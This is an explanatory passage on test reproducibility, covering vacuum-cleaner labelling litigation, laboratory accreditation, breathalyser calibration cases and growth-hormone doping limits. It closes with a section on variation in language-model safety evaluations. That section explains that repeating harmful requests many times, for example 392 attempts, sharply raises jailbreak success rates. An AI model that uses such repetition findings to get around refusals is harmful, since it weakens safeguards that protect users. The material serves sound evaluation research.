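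More testing can narrow the guard band. When so much of the variation is between laboratories, a regulator who can afford four tests should have four laboratories run one each. Averaging their results reduces the standard deviation from 3.8 to 1.9 g, which shrinks the guard band to 3.1 g and lets the manufacturer aim for 56.9 g instead of 53.8 g. Averaging four tests from one laboratory would reduce the standard deviation only to 3.4 g, because the laboratory's own deviation affects all four readings.

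### What agreement leaves out

None of these calculations can detect an error that all the laboratories share. Suppose every laboratory in the example used sensors calibrated against the same faulty reference, so every reading was 10 g too low. The model's true average would be 62.5 g, above the limit, but the laboratories would report 52.5 g. Both standard deviations, the 10.6 g limit and the results of the outlier checks would not change.

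ISO's later editions use *precision* for how closely results agree with each other, and *trueness* for how close their average is to a true or accepted value. A constant error cancels out in a comparison of two results, but not in a comparison of one result with a legal limit. ASTM designed E691 to estimate precision only, although the same data can help estimate bias if the laboratories test a material with an accepted reference value. JCGM 106 assumes that the laboratory has already corrected any significant systematic errors it knows about, so a guard band does not protect against undetected ones.

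ISO observes that in many technical situations the test method alone defines the property, so there is no independent true value to compare results with. This is partly true of a dummy's chest deceleration, since nobody has a perfect dummy to check the others against. A round robin also cannot show whether a test reflects real use. Dyson and the European Commission litigated that problem for years in a case about vacuum cleaners.

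### The vacuum cleaner with no dust in it

From September 2014, mains-powered vacuum cleaners sold in the European Union had to carry an energy label. The European Commission set the rules in a 2013 regulation, under a directive that required it to inform buyers about energy consumption "during use". Laboratories calculated a cleaner's energy class from its electricity consumption and the amount of dust it picked up. They tested it with an empty dust container.

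Dyson makes bagless vacuum cleaners that spin the dust out of the air. It argued that other cleaners lose suction as dust builds up, so testing them with an empty container made them look better than they were. In October 2013 it asked the EU's General Court to annul the regulation. Dyson preferred a test in which the laboratory loads the container with dust. That test is in section 5.9 of a standard from Cenelec, the European committee for electrical standards.

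The regulation required "reliable, accurate and reproducible" measurements, and the Commission defended the empty test on those grounds. Laboratories had checked the empty test in round robins, which the judgments call "circular" tests, but the Commission said they had not checked the loaded test this way. In *Dyson v Commission* (2015), the General Court of the European Union accepted this argument and dismissed the case. It held that establishing reproducibility in practice required round robins, and that Dyson had relied on a single laboratory test. It also thought Dyson was reading "during use" too broadly, because any test of a vacuum cleaner involves using it.

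Dyson appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which set aside most of that decision in its *Judgment of the Court (Ninth Chamber) of 11 May 2017* (2017). The judges found that the General Court had misrepresented Dyson's evidence. Dyson had said that several laboratories, not one, had tested the method. This mistake was not decisive by itself, because testing in several laboratories is a round robin only if they use the same sample.

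The General Court had also failed to answer Dyson's argument that a method could be reproducible without a round robin. Dyson had cited Cenelec's duty to publish clear and accurate standards, a report from an accredited laboratory and a statement by an employee who had helped to develop the method. The Court of Justice held that the General Court could not insist on round robins without explaining why this evidence was inadequate, but it did not decide whether the evidence was good enough.

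On the statistics, the General Court had the better argument. If several laboratories test different vacuum cleaners, nobody can separate differences between laboratories from differences between machines. A laboratory that states only that a method is reproducible has not said how far two results might differ. But without a round robin, the loaded test's reproducibility was merely unmeasured, and it might still have been good.

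The Court of Justice then held that "during use" meant actual conditions of use, an essential element of the directive that the Commission had no power to disregard. The Commission had to choose a test "as close as possible to actual conditions of use", with some dust in the container, while taking account of scientific validity and the accuracy of the information given to consumers. The Court sent the case back, mainly to establish whether the loaded test was reproducible.

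The General Court never answered that question. In *Dyson v Commission* (2018), it interpreted the higher court's ruling as setting two conditions, both of which a test had to meet:

- The container had to hold some dust.
- The test had to be scientifically valid and give consumers accurate information.

The Commission argued that Cenelec's studies all showed that only an empty test gave comparable results across laboratories. The General Court replied that the empty test failed the dust condition, so there was no need to consider the other condition. It added that if no loaded test was good enough, the Commission could ask lawmakers to change the directive. The court annulled the whole regulation because all the information on the label depended on the empty test.

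The judges here rejected a test because it did not resemble real use, without deciding whether the alternative was reproducible. Reproducibility had been the deciding issue in the American case of 1972, when the court rejected a dummy because its readings were not reproducible and left open whether it resembled a human body. Both regulators had chosen the test they thought was the best available, but the judges in each case held that this did not excuse failing to meet the legal requirements.

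### Was the loaded test good enough?

Evidence on this came out when Dyson sued for €176.1 million in damages. To win, it had to show that the Commission's breach was sufficiently serious, so the General Court finally examined the loaded test. The judgment, *Dyson and Others v Commission* (2021), describes a method with no single definition of a loaded container. The laboratory fed in test dust until one of three things happened:

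- an indicator on the cleaner showed that the container needed emptying or replacing
- the pressure measured inside the cleaner had dropped by 40%
- the laboratory had added 100 grams of dust per litre of the container's usable volume.

One cleaner might therefore stop with much less dust in it than another. According to a note in the standard, the method did not represent a specific level of filling. The General Court concluded that the test could show how one cleaner's performance fell as it filled, but could not compare models fairly. This problem is separate from reproducibility, because two laboratories might agree perfectly on the results for each cleaner even if one cleaner was nearly full and the other nearly empty.

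In its 2004 request to Cenelec, the Commission had already suggested round robins as a way to establish margins of error, and asked for methods that reflected actual use as far as possible. According to a 2008 funding agreement, the experts would be very reluctant to put a draft standard to a vote without round robins. Cenelec eventually ran one on airflow, a major influence on how much dust a cleaner picks up, using containers that were empty, half loaded or loaded with 200 grams. It reported in February 2019 that reproducibility got worse as the amount of dust increased.

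The results did not entirely support Dyson's view of energy consumption either. Cenelec found that cleaners tended to use less electricity as they filled. A review for the Commission that June added that this partly offset the fact that they picked up less dust. It recognised that an empty, clean container did not reflect normal use, but judged the technical uncertainties too great to adopt a test with a partly filled one.

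Dyson's one good counterargument was that the Commission had accepted the loaded method in a companion regulation, for testing how long a motor lasts. The judges answered that the durability test only had to show whether a motor outlasted a fixed threshold, whereas the label had to relate electricity consumption to dust pick-up. The distinction is fair, because a method can be precise enough to identify motors that wear out early without being precise enough to rank cleaners by energy class.

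The General Court dismissed the claim. It found that the Commission had had legitimate doubts about the loaded test and that its breach was excusable. The judges also read the 2017 ruling as requiring a balance between realistic conditions and scientific validity, whereas the 2018 judgment annulling the regulation had treated these as separate requirements. Balancing them makes more sense for an engineer, who can often make a test more realistic only by accepting more variation. The empty test would still have breached the directive, because it used no dust and the directive required the Commission to measure consumption during use.

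The Court of Justice upheld the dismissal in January 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Dyson's claim for damages definitively dismissed*. By then the annulment had been in force for almost five years, and the EU still had no replacement label for vacuum cleaners. The journalist Van Campenhout reported that the EU aimed to propose new rules that year.

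## Accredited laboratories and calibration records in court (1999 to 2023)

A legal dispute over a test result is usually about one reading from one laboratory. The party relying on that reading has to show that the laboratory had sound equipment, followed the method and kept records to prove it. Since 1999, laboratories in many countries have based that proof on one standard, ISO/IEC 17025, which ISO publishes jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission.

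### What ISO/IEC 17025 requires

The standard covers any laboratory that does testing or calibration, whether it works on toys, blood or crash-test dummies. A laboratory that uses a published method to measure the lead in a toy's plastic must first verify that its staff and equipment can achieve the performance the method requires. If the laboratory wrote the method or changed a published one, it must *validate* the method by producing evidence that it suits its intended use. For example, the laboratory might test plastics with known amounts of lead and compare its results with those amounts.

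An accredited laboratory's balances and other measuring instruments need traceable calibrations. The laboratory must also identify whatever could shift the result, such as weighing errors or impure reference solutions, and estimate the combined uncertainty. If it reports a pass or fail, it must document its decision rule.

The laboratory must also define the skills each job needs, authorise people for particular tasks and monitor their work. It must look for threats to its impartiality, such as a manager who wants to please a large client, and remove or reduce them.

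Records must be complete enough for the laboratory to repeat a test under conditions as close as possible to the original. Staff write down observations when they make them. If someone corrects a figure, the laboratory keeps the original figure and records who changed it and when. When a laboratory discovers a fault in its work, it must consider whether the fault affected earlier results.

### How outsiders check a laboratory

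An accreditation body sends assessors who know the type of test. They read the laboratory's procedures, question its staff and watch them work. They may also pick a finished report and trace it back through the raw data to the calibration certificates. The laboratory must deal with the faults they find before it gets accreditation, and assessors check it again at intervals.

Accreditation applies only to the tests or calibrations that the accreditation body lists in a document called a *scope*. ANAB, an American accreditation body, issued a *Scope of Accreditation* (2023) to the Massachusetts State Police's Office of Alcohol Testing, which calibrates breathalysers. It lists the instrument, the procedure, the measuring ranges and the uncertainty for each range. Between 0.080 and 0.199 grams of alcohol per 210 litres of vapour, the uncertainty is 0.005 grams. The legal limit for drivers is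 equivalent to 0.08 grams, so a properly calibrated machine that shows 0.083 may be measuring breath that is under the limit.

Assessors visit only occasionally, so laboratories also take part in proficiency tests. The organiser converts each laboratory's result into a *z-score*:

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) ÷ standard deviation set for the test

If a laboratory reports 112 parts per million of lead, the assigned value is 100 and the standard deviation is 5, then z = (112 − 100) ÷ 5 = 2.4. By the usual convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, one of 3 or more in either direction is unsatisfactory, and anything in between is questionable. A score of 2.4 is questionable, so this laboratory would have to look for a problem.

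The score depends heavily on how the organiser sets the standard deviation and the assigned value. With a standard deviation of 10, the same laboratory would score 1.2 and pass. The assigned value may be the amount of lead the organiser added to the sample or the average of the participants' results. If it is the average, the scores will not show an error that all the participants share. Laboratories also usually know which samples belong to the proficiency test and may take more care with them than with routine work.

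Accreditation bodies also check each other. Those that pass can join ILAC's mutual recognition arrangement, which took effect in 2001. Members agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent to their own. A factory in Vietnam can use a local accredited laboratory for a product it sells in Germany if the German authorities accept the arrangement for that product, but ILAC's members cannot force them to.

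### Toys and other children's products

American law on children's products relies on this system. In 2007 companies recalled millions of toys, many because of lead paint, and Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. Unlike a carmaker, a company that makes or imports a product for children aged 12 or under must send samples to an outside laboratory and base its certificate on the results.

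The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission decides which laboratories may do this work but leaves most of the technical assessment to accreditation bodies. A laboratory needs ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation from a member of the ILAC arrangement, and the accreditation must cover the specific test, such as the one for the 100 parts per million limit on lead in a product's accessible parts.

A manufacturer may own the laboratory, but if its stake is 10% or more, the laboratory must meet extra conditions. Laboratory staff must be able to tell the commission in confidence about any pressure from the manufacturer. The manufacturer normally has to repeat the outside tests at least once a year while production continues. It can wait up to three years if it also tests its products in its own accredited laboratory.

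A company can face a recall even if its product has a passing report. The outside laboratory tests only the samples it receives, and the factory may change its paint supplier the following month. The commission can buy the toy in a shop, test it and act on the result.

Accreditation anywhere is evidence that a laboratory can run a test competently, but a competent laboratory can still make a mistake on a particular day. Accreditation also doesn't show that the test measures the right thing. An accredited laboratory could have flawlessly run the European Union's test of vacuum cleaners with empty containers without finding out how they perform as they fill with dust. Three disputes, two over drunk driving and one over doping, show how courts have dealt with these limits.

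### A missing thermometer in New Jersey

New Jersey's police began using the Alcotest, a breathalyser made by the company Draeger, in 2000. The state's highest court accepted its results in 2008 and required the police to recalibrate every machine twice a year. A police coordinator does this by heating solutions with known amounts of alcohol to about 34 °C, the usual temperature of human breath, and passing the vapour into the machine. If a solution is too cool, it gives off less alcohol than the machine is set for, and the machine will then overstate the alcohol in drivers' breath.

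For this reason, the coordinator had to place a separate thermometer in each solution and stop if its temperature was more than 0.2 °C above or below 34 °C. The thermometer's readings were traceable to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency responsible for units of measurement.

In 2016 a grand jury indicted a coordinator, Marc Dennis, for leaving out this step, and the state accused him of certifying that he had done it. The allegation concerned three machines, but over several years the police had tested 20,667 people on machines that Dennis calibrated. One of them, Eileen Cassidy, had pleaded guilty solely because of her breath test and wanted to withdraw her plea. The state asked its highest court to decide in a single case whether the results were reliable without the thermometer, and argued that they were.

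In *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court disagreed and ruled the results inadmissible. It relied on a 198-page report by Joseph Lisa, a retired judge who had watched a demonstration of the calibration and heard the experts. One of them, Andreas Stolz, testified that an undetected error of one degree would shift the machine's readings by 7%. The court gave the example of a driver at 0.075% whom the machine reads as 0.082%. A 7% increase would actually give 0.080%, which still reaches the legal limit. At the same rate, the permitted error of 0.2 °C would change a reading by only about 1.4%.

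The state mainly argued that the thermometer was redundant. Two probes made by Draeger also measured the temperature during the calibration, and Draeger had calibrated them against traceable instruments. According to the state, a bad calibration would escape notice only if ten things went wrong at once. No other state that used the Alcotest required the extra thermometer.

Lisa found that three fairly minor errors would be enough. They would not often coincide, but he expected some miscalibrations to go undetected among the roughly 1,200 procedures the police carried out each year. He also gave little weight to other states' practices because Draeger customised the machine for each state.

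The Draeger probes could not replace the thermometer because their readings were not traceable. Draeger's process lacked an unbroken chain of comparisons and an estimate of the overall uncertainty. The probes also came from the same company as the breathalyser. Thomas Brettell, who had designed the calibration procedure and testified for the state, said he had included the thermometer in case Draeger's laboratory had a bias. If Draeger had used a wrong reference temperature, its heaters and both probes could have been wrong by the same amount and still agreed.

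The New Jersey Supreme Court excluded the readings because nobody knew how uncertain they were, not because it found any driver's reading wrong. This was strict, given the procedure's many other checks, but fair. The state had the burden of proof and, as Lisa pointed out, had not measured how much reliability the calibration lost without the thermometer. By then it was also too late to find out how warm Dennis's solutions had been.

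The chain of traceability for the old results therefore could not be restored. The court vacated Cassidy's conviction, although she had died, and ordered the state to tell everyone affected. According to a later order of the New Jersey Supreme Court (2019), the defendant had pleaded guilty or been found guilty in more than 13,000 of the 20,667 cases. For future calibrations, the court recommended that coordinators write down each thermometer reading. A written reading gives another person something to check beyond a signed claim that the temperature was taken.

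### Withheld worksheets in Massachusetts

Massachusetts introduced a newer model, the Alcotest 9510, in June 2011. The Office of Alcohol Testing, a unit of four scientists in the State Police crime laboratory, calibrated and certified each machine once a year. Courts admitted the results without question until 2015, when the state's highest court ruled that defendants could challenge the science behind breath tests. About 600 defendants jointly challenged the 9510 in *Commonwealth v. Ananias*, and courts put thousands of other prosecutions on hold.

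According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth vs. Lindsey A. Hallinan* (2023), the trial judge, Robert Brennan, found in February 2017 that the machine itself could give reliable results. But the office had no written procedure for calibrating it until September 2014. Its scientists had ticked boxes on worksheets and passed on the details by "word of mouth around the lab". Brennan therefore presumed that results from machines calibrated before then were unreliable, though he let prosecutors try to prove that a particular machine had been calibrated properly.

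At one of the hearings that followed, in August 2017, a judge discovered that the office had withheld records of failed calibrations. Brennan had earlier ordered it to hand over all its worksheets. It produced 1,976, of which 11 recorded a failure, and deliberately withheld another 432 that did. The calibration failure rate was about 0.6% in the worksheets the defendants had seen and about 18% with the withheld ones included.

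The office's supervisor, Melissa O'Meara, later said she thought the failures had no bearing on any case, since the police never used a machine until it had passed. Her point about the final pass is reasonable, but it doesn't justify withholding the records. When a machine failed, the office usually set it aside for a while and tested it again. If a machine fails and then passes without a repair, the machine or the procedure used to check it may be unstable. A defendant would want to know about the first failure, just as a carmaker would want to know if a crash-test dummy had failed before it passed.

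State investigators found that the office had a history of withholding evidence and disregarding court orders. In October 2017 the state's public safety secretary told it to obtain accreditation within a year. Prosecutors and defendants then agreed to exclude more results and to notify about 27,000 people whose cases had ended unfavorably after a breath test on the 9510. Duke Law's *Revisiting Breath Test Evidence in Mass* (2018) reported more than 35,000 affected test results, a figure that may include tests that never led to a conviction or plea.

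The two sides disagreed about when the exclusion should end. Prosecutors proposed 31 August 2017, by which time the defendants had received the missing worksheets. The defendants wanted it to last until the office was accredited. In January 2019, Brennan ruled that it would end only after the office had applied to ANAB for accreditation, with an application that was substantially likely to succeed. He also set six other conditions, two about publishing the accreditation documents and four about giving evidence to defendants and training staff to do so.

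That July, in the Massachusetts District Court's *Memorandum of Decision on Commonwealth's Motion to Admit Breath Tests Results* (2019), Brennan decided that the office had met all seven. The office had applied on 28 February. ANAB completed its assessment on 12 June and granted accreditation the next day, according to its *Scope of Accreditation* (2025). The prosecutors and defendants did not receive the assessment until 8 July, and Brennan remarked that the delay inspired little confidence. He still accepted the prosecutors' argument that ANAB's approval showed the application had been likely to succeed from the start, because ANAB had assessed procedures already in place in February.

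The office met the last condition, a minor one, on 18 April 2019, when it posted information about ANAB's requirements online with a link for buying the documents. Results from machines calibrated and certified on or after that date therefore became admissible again.

Accreditation helped make the evidence admissible again by giving the judge an outside opinion on whether the office's procedures were sound. But the calibrations did not suddenly improve on 18 April. The office had used a written procedure since September 2014, and Brennan at first presumed that results from then on were reliable. He later excluded them because the office had hidden its records. An accreditation body can check that a laboratory keeps its failed worksheets, but it took a court order to ensure that defendants would see them.

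In October 2013, Lindsay Hallinan gave a reading of 0.23% at a police checkpoint. She admitted the facts of the charge the following month because her lawyer thought the reading made the case unwinnable. It was nearly three times the legal limit, and a calibration error that large seems unlikely. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court still ruled in April 2023 that she and other defendants in her position did not have to prove any link between the office's misconduct and their own tests. The misconduct had denied defendants a fair chance to challenge the machines, and the judges thought it wrong to make tens of thousands of people prove that one by one.

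Courts did not automatically overturn their convictions. Each defendant who pleaded guilty still has to show a reasonable probability that they would not have pleaded guilty had they known about the misconduct. *Breath Test Litigation Update* (Silvia, 2023) points out that the breath test is often not the only evidence. In *Commonwealth vs. D.H.* (2025), the Massachusetts Appeals Court upheld the denial of a new trial to a man who had pleaded guilty in 2017.

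The first published text of the Hallinan decision covers breath tests taken up to 18 April 2019, but the Massachusetts Appeals Court (2024) quotes it as covering tests on machines last certified before that date. The office certifies machines once a year, so under the quoted wording a machine certified in early April 2019 could have kept producing excluded results until the spring of 2020.

### A doping limit based on 48 samples

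Nobody disputed the legal limit in the two breath-test cases. In the case of the Estonian skier Andrus Veerpalu, the tribunal accepted the laboratory's work but not the limit.

Veerpalu, who had won two Olympic gold medals, gave blood in January 2011, and a laboratory in Cologne tested it for manufactured growth hormone. The body makes growth hormone in several molecular forms, but the manufactured version contains only one. Injecting it raises the proportion of that form in the blood, so the laboratory measured the ratio of that form to the others, using two test kits with different antibodies. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) had set a *decision limit* for each kit, and a ratio above the limit counted as evidence of doping. The ratios in an athlete's first sample (A) and back-up sample (B) had to exceed the limits for both kits.

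| Kit | Decision limit | Veerpalu's A sample | Veerpalu's B sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kit 1 | 1.81 | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Kit 2 | 1.68 | 3.07 | 2.00 |

The International Ski Federation banned him for three years. He appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, a tribunal in Switzerland that settles sporting disputes. Its 2013 award, *Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation*, deals separately with the laboratory, the test and the limits.

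Accreditation gave the federation a strong advantage on the first of these. Under the anti-doping rules, the arbitrators had to presume that an accredited laboratory had followed proper procedures, unless the athlete proved a departure that could have caused the result. Veerpalu argued that the accreditation was out of date because the kits' tubes had a new coating, but the arbitrators answered that the coating did not make it a new test. In any case, Germany's accreditation body, a member of the ILAC arrangement, had renewed the laboratory's accreditation a few weeks before it tested his blood.

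They also accepted that the test was scientifically sound, but this did not settle whether the decision limits were right. Accreditation concerns a laboratory's ability to carry out a test, and the arbitrators noted that decision limits were "currently not evaluated in any accreditation procedures". The federation therefore had no presumption in its favour on this point and had to prove its case to the arbitrators' "comfortable satisfaction", a standard between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

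WADA said its limits had a *specificity* of 99.99%, meaning only one clean sample in 10,000 would exceed them. It had calculated them from a study of athletes' blood in 2009. Ratios tended to be higher in athletes of African origin than in white athletes, so WADA could not combine the two groups. To protect clean athletes, it used the group that gave the higher limits. That left 45 men's samples for kit 1 and 48 for kit 2.

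Forty-eight samples are too few to reliably observe a one-in-10,000 event. A 95% chance of seeing one such reading would require about 30,000 clean samples. WADA instead fitted a curve to the samples it had and read the limit from the curve's far end. The limit therefore depends on the choice of curve, because two curves can match the same 48 readings and still differ a good deal at the far end.

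WADA had started with a lognormal curve, but this no longer fitted the data after it ran two further studies to check the limits. It switched to a gamma curve, which fitted better and suggested that the original limits were, if anything, generous to athletes. The arbitrators thought the lognormal curve would have given significantly higher limits with the new data. They accepted that it fitted badly, but were not satisfied that WADA could rely on the gamma curve without reservation.

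There were good statistical reasons for changing the curve, but the federation's explanation of the change hurt its case more than the change itself did. Its experts first told the arbitrators that WADA had used the lognormal curve for the later studies as well. The federation corrected this only after the arbitrators sent it a second set of questions. Outside scientists had reviewed the test before a journal published it, but the federation offered no evidence that anyone independent had reviewed the calculation of the limits.

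The arbitrators also could not tell which samples WADA had left out, or why. WADA had to exclude athletes who were doping, since their high ratios would have raised the limit and let other dopers pass. But if it also excluded clean athletes with high ratios, the limit would be too low, and athletes like them would seem guilty. Without a written reason for each exclusion, nobody outside WADA could check whether it had excluded clean athletes too.

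Further data might have made up for the small first study, but when WADA published the limits in June 2010, it had only 142 relevant men's samples for kit 2. Another study added 352 after Veerpalu had given his blood. His B sample was closest to the limit on kit 2, and the arbitrators could not rule out that a properly calculated limit would have cleared him. They decided in his favour but stressed that the limits were not necessarily wrong.

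A new laboratory or accreditation would not have fixed this fault. The arbitrators suggested new studies and recommended that WADA record its reasons for every sample it excluded. WADA issued recalculated limits in 2014. Earlier that year, another panel had banned the German cyclist Patrick Sinkewitz for eight years over the same hormone. According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Eight year suspension imposed on Patrick Sinkewitz*, the panel did not think that Veerpalu's case had undermined the decision limits themselves. Sinkewitz's result was not borderline, so doubt about where the limit should be did not help him.

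## Why repeated language-model safety tests give different results (2023 to 2026)

Language-model safety tests are easier to repeat than crash tests, which destroy a car each time. An evaluator can send a model the same request a thousand times, and its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, do not wear out as a crash-test dummy's foam does. Even so, two runs of the same safety test can give different attack success rates. Some of the variation comes from graders disagreeing about the same answer, but much of it arises before grading, from what the evaluator asks and how the software computes the answers.

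### Random sampling

The software that runs a model uses a random-number generator to pick tokens. The generator starts from a number called the *seed* and calculates a series of numbers that look random. An evaluator who reuses a seed gets the same series, while a new seed gives a different series and often a different answer. At a temperature of zero, the software makes no random draws, so the seed should make no difference.

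*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often refusals change with the seed and the temperature. Four small models from Meta, Alibaba and Google each answered 876 harmful requests with five seeds at each of four temperatures, producing 70,080 answers. Another model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, graded each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

Larsen's stability index is the share of a request's answers that received the most common grade. If a model refuses four times and complies once, the index is 0.8. The average fell from 0.977 at a temperature of 0 to 0.942 at 1.0. Both figures are close to 1 because the models gave most requests the same kind of answer every time. The table shows the share of requests for which the five grades were not all the same.

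| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Requests involving copyright were by far the least stable, with an average index of 0.57 across all temperatures, compared with 0.99 for requests about self-harm. A test with many borderline requests will therefore look less repeatable than one with few. The grading scale also affects how repeatable a test looks. When Larsen counted partial help as a refusal, the share of requests whose grades changed across all temperatures fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

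Larsen concludes that one answer per request is not enough. For Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1.0, a single answer matched the most common of the five grades only 90.3% of the time. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether a model will refuse a particular request, but less serious for the overall attack success rate, because an unlucky answer to one request tends to offset a lucky answer to another. If 175 of the 876 requests had an even chance of drawing a harmful answer and the results for the other 701 never changed, the overall rate would have a standard deviation of √(175 × 0.25) ÷ 876, or about 0.8 percentage points.

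Chance affects results more when a test uses fewer requests. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) describes tests of six models with 100 attack prompts and five seeds. The standard deviation between runs was as high as 4.8 percentage points, close to the 5 points expected from 100 coin tosses. Five runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely, but a regulator who relied on a single run of that size could easily be off by 5 points.

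Seeds affect training as well. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models (trained them further) on harmless questions and answers. They repeated the training with five seeds and kept everything else the same. In the most extreme case, one seed produced a model that fulfilled 73% of 440 unsafe requests, and another produced one that fulfilled 82%. Some of that gap probably came from sampling, but the rest was a real difference between the models, which repeating the test on only one of them would not have revealed.

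### Why a temperature of zero still varies

Language models can answer the same request differently even at a temperature of zero, which should make their answers identical. In Larsen's tests at that setting, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers to 73.4% of the requests, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the American AI company published in September 2025, traces the cause to the way servers handle many users at once:

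1. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. A computer that kept only three digits would store 1,004 as 1,000.
2. The order of addition therefore affects the result. On that computer, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which it rounds to 1,010.
3. A model calculates each token's probability from a huge number of long sums. To save time, a graphics chip splits these sums into parts and then combines the results. How it splits them depends on how much work it has.
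4. A server groups the requests that arrive together into a *batch* and processes them at once. When traffic changes, the size of the batch changes, and the chip may add the same numbers in a different order.
5. The results differ very slightly. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that can be enough to change which one comes first, and the model then continues from a different text.

When the lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, the result was exactly the same each time. Many engineers had blamed the chips for the differing results, because their processors work in parallel and can finish in an unpredictable order. But the chip is consistent as long as the batch stays the same. A person using a hosted model shares the batch with other users and can't control how many there are.

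The lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Once two answers to the same request differ, they seldom match again. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time, then repeated them in the changing batches of a busy server. The two answers to each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they shared almost no further stretches of text.

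Some large models have another source of variation. They send each token to only a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts, and each expert can process only a limited number of tokens at once. *DiFR* (2025) explains that which experts process one user's text can therefore depend on what other users are sending at that moment.

A model's answers to the same request can differ in wording without differing in safety. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent each of 370 harmful requests to two models five times at a temperature of zero. The wording differed in 98% of the repeated answers from one model, DeepSeek-V3, but neither model went from a safe answer to an unsafe one when a request was repeated.

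Larsen's figure for the same temperature was 5% to 12% of requests. The two studies used different models, but grading probably explains part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues' grader chose between safe and unsafe at a temperature of zero, whereas Larsen's chose between three labels at a temperature of 1.0. At least 9 of the 81 Qwen 2.5 requests whose grades changed had received five identical answers, so those changes came from the grader alone. Larsen's requests also included the unstable copyright category, which Zhou and colleagues did not use.

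At a temperature of zero, batching probably adds little error to an overall success rate. It matters more if a regulator objects to one particular answer and the developer cannot reproduce it.

### The cost of identical answers

Thinking Machines Lab also removed the effect by rewriting the main calculations so that the chip always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical.

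The fix slows the model down. In a separate test, a small model normally took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers. It took 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. The improved version therefore took 61.5% longer than normal, which reduced throughput, the amount of text the server produces per second, by 38%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) mistakenly gives the loss of throughput as 61.5%. The same paper reports that the team behind SGLang, a program for running models, later reduced the overhead to about 34%.

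Gond and colleagues found a larger loss of speed when one request slowed down all the others. A server handling 11 requests normally produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower calculations, and the rate fell to 415. Their system, LLM-42, generates text at full speed and then recalculates the latest tokens in a batch of fixed size. If a token does not match, the system discards it and everything after it, then continues from that point. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

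Evaluators can usually accept these drawbacks, because a safety test may need only a few thousand answers. A company serving millions of people has much less reason to accept them, and an outside evaluator cannot turn on the fix in the company's data centre. Even with the fix, two laboratories can expect identical answers only if they use the same hardware and software.

The fix also doesn't control random sampling. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes the random draws, which a fixed seed controls, from rounding, which a fixed order of calculation controls. An evaluator who wants identical answers at a temperature of 0.7 needs to control both. But identical answers may not be typical. If a seed happens to produce unusually few harmful answers, every repeat with that seed will too.

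### How many attempts

When answers vary, someone who keeps asking has a better chance of getting a harmful one. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
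| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 392 | 98% |

An attack success rate is meaningless without the number of attempts, just as a truck's stopping distance is without its speed.

The last row of the table comes from a study that Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The study reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one. Its researchers had generated 392 answers to each request for the new attack and judged the most promising one, but had judged a single answer for the older attack, so nobody could tell from these figures which attack was more effective.

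Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests, with no attack, to Llama 2 7B Chat. They sent each request 50 times at a very high temperature and got at least one answer graded as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of that attack's apparent effectiveness may have come from repetition. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that papers often define the success rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code.

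A regulator cannot convert a success rate for one attempt per request into a rate for 100 attempts, because the conversion formula applies to only one request at a time. Suppose two models both have a 1% success rate with one attempt per request. Model A has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer on each attempt, whatever the request. Model B always gives a harmful answer to the same 1% of requests and always refuses the rest. With 100 attempts per request, the share of requests that get at least one harmful answer rises to 63% for model A and stays at 1% for model B.

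Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments. The success rate for a single attempt stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for 49 attempts rose with temperature because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but an evaluator who reused the same seed 100 times would mostly get the same answer. The regulator has to specify the number of attempts, which depends on whether the rule is meant to cover a person who asks once or one who keeps trying. A high number also makes grading errors matter more, since one false alarm in 100 answers is enough to count the request as a success.

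### How many requests

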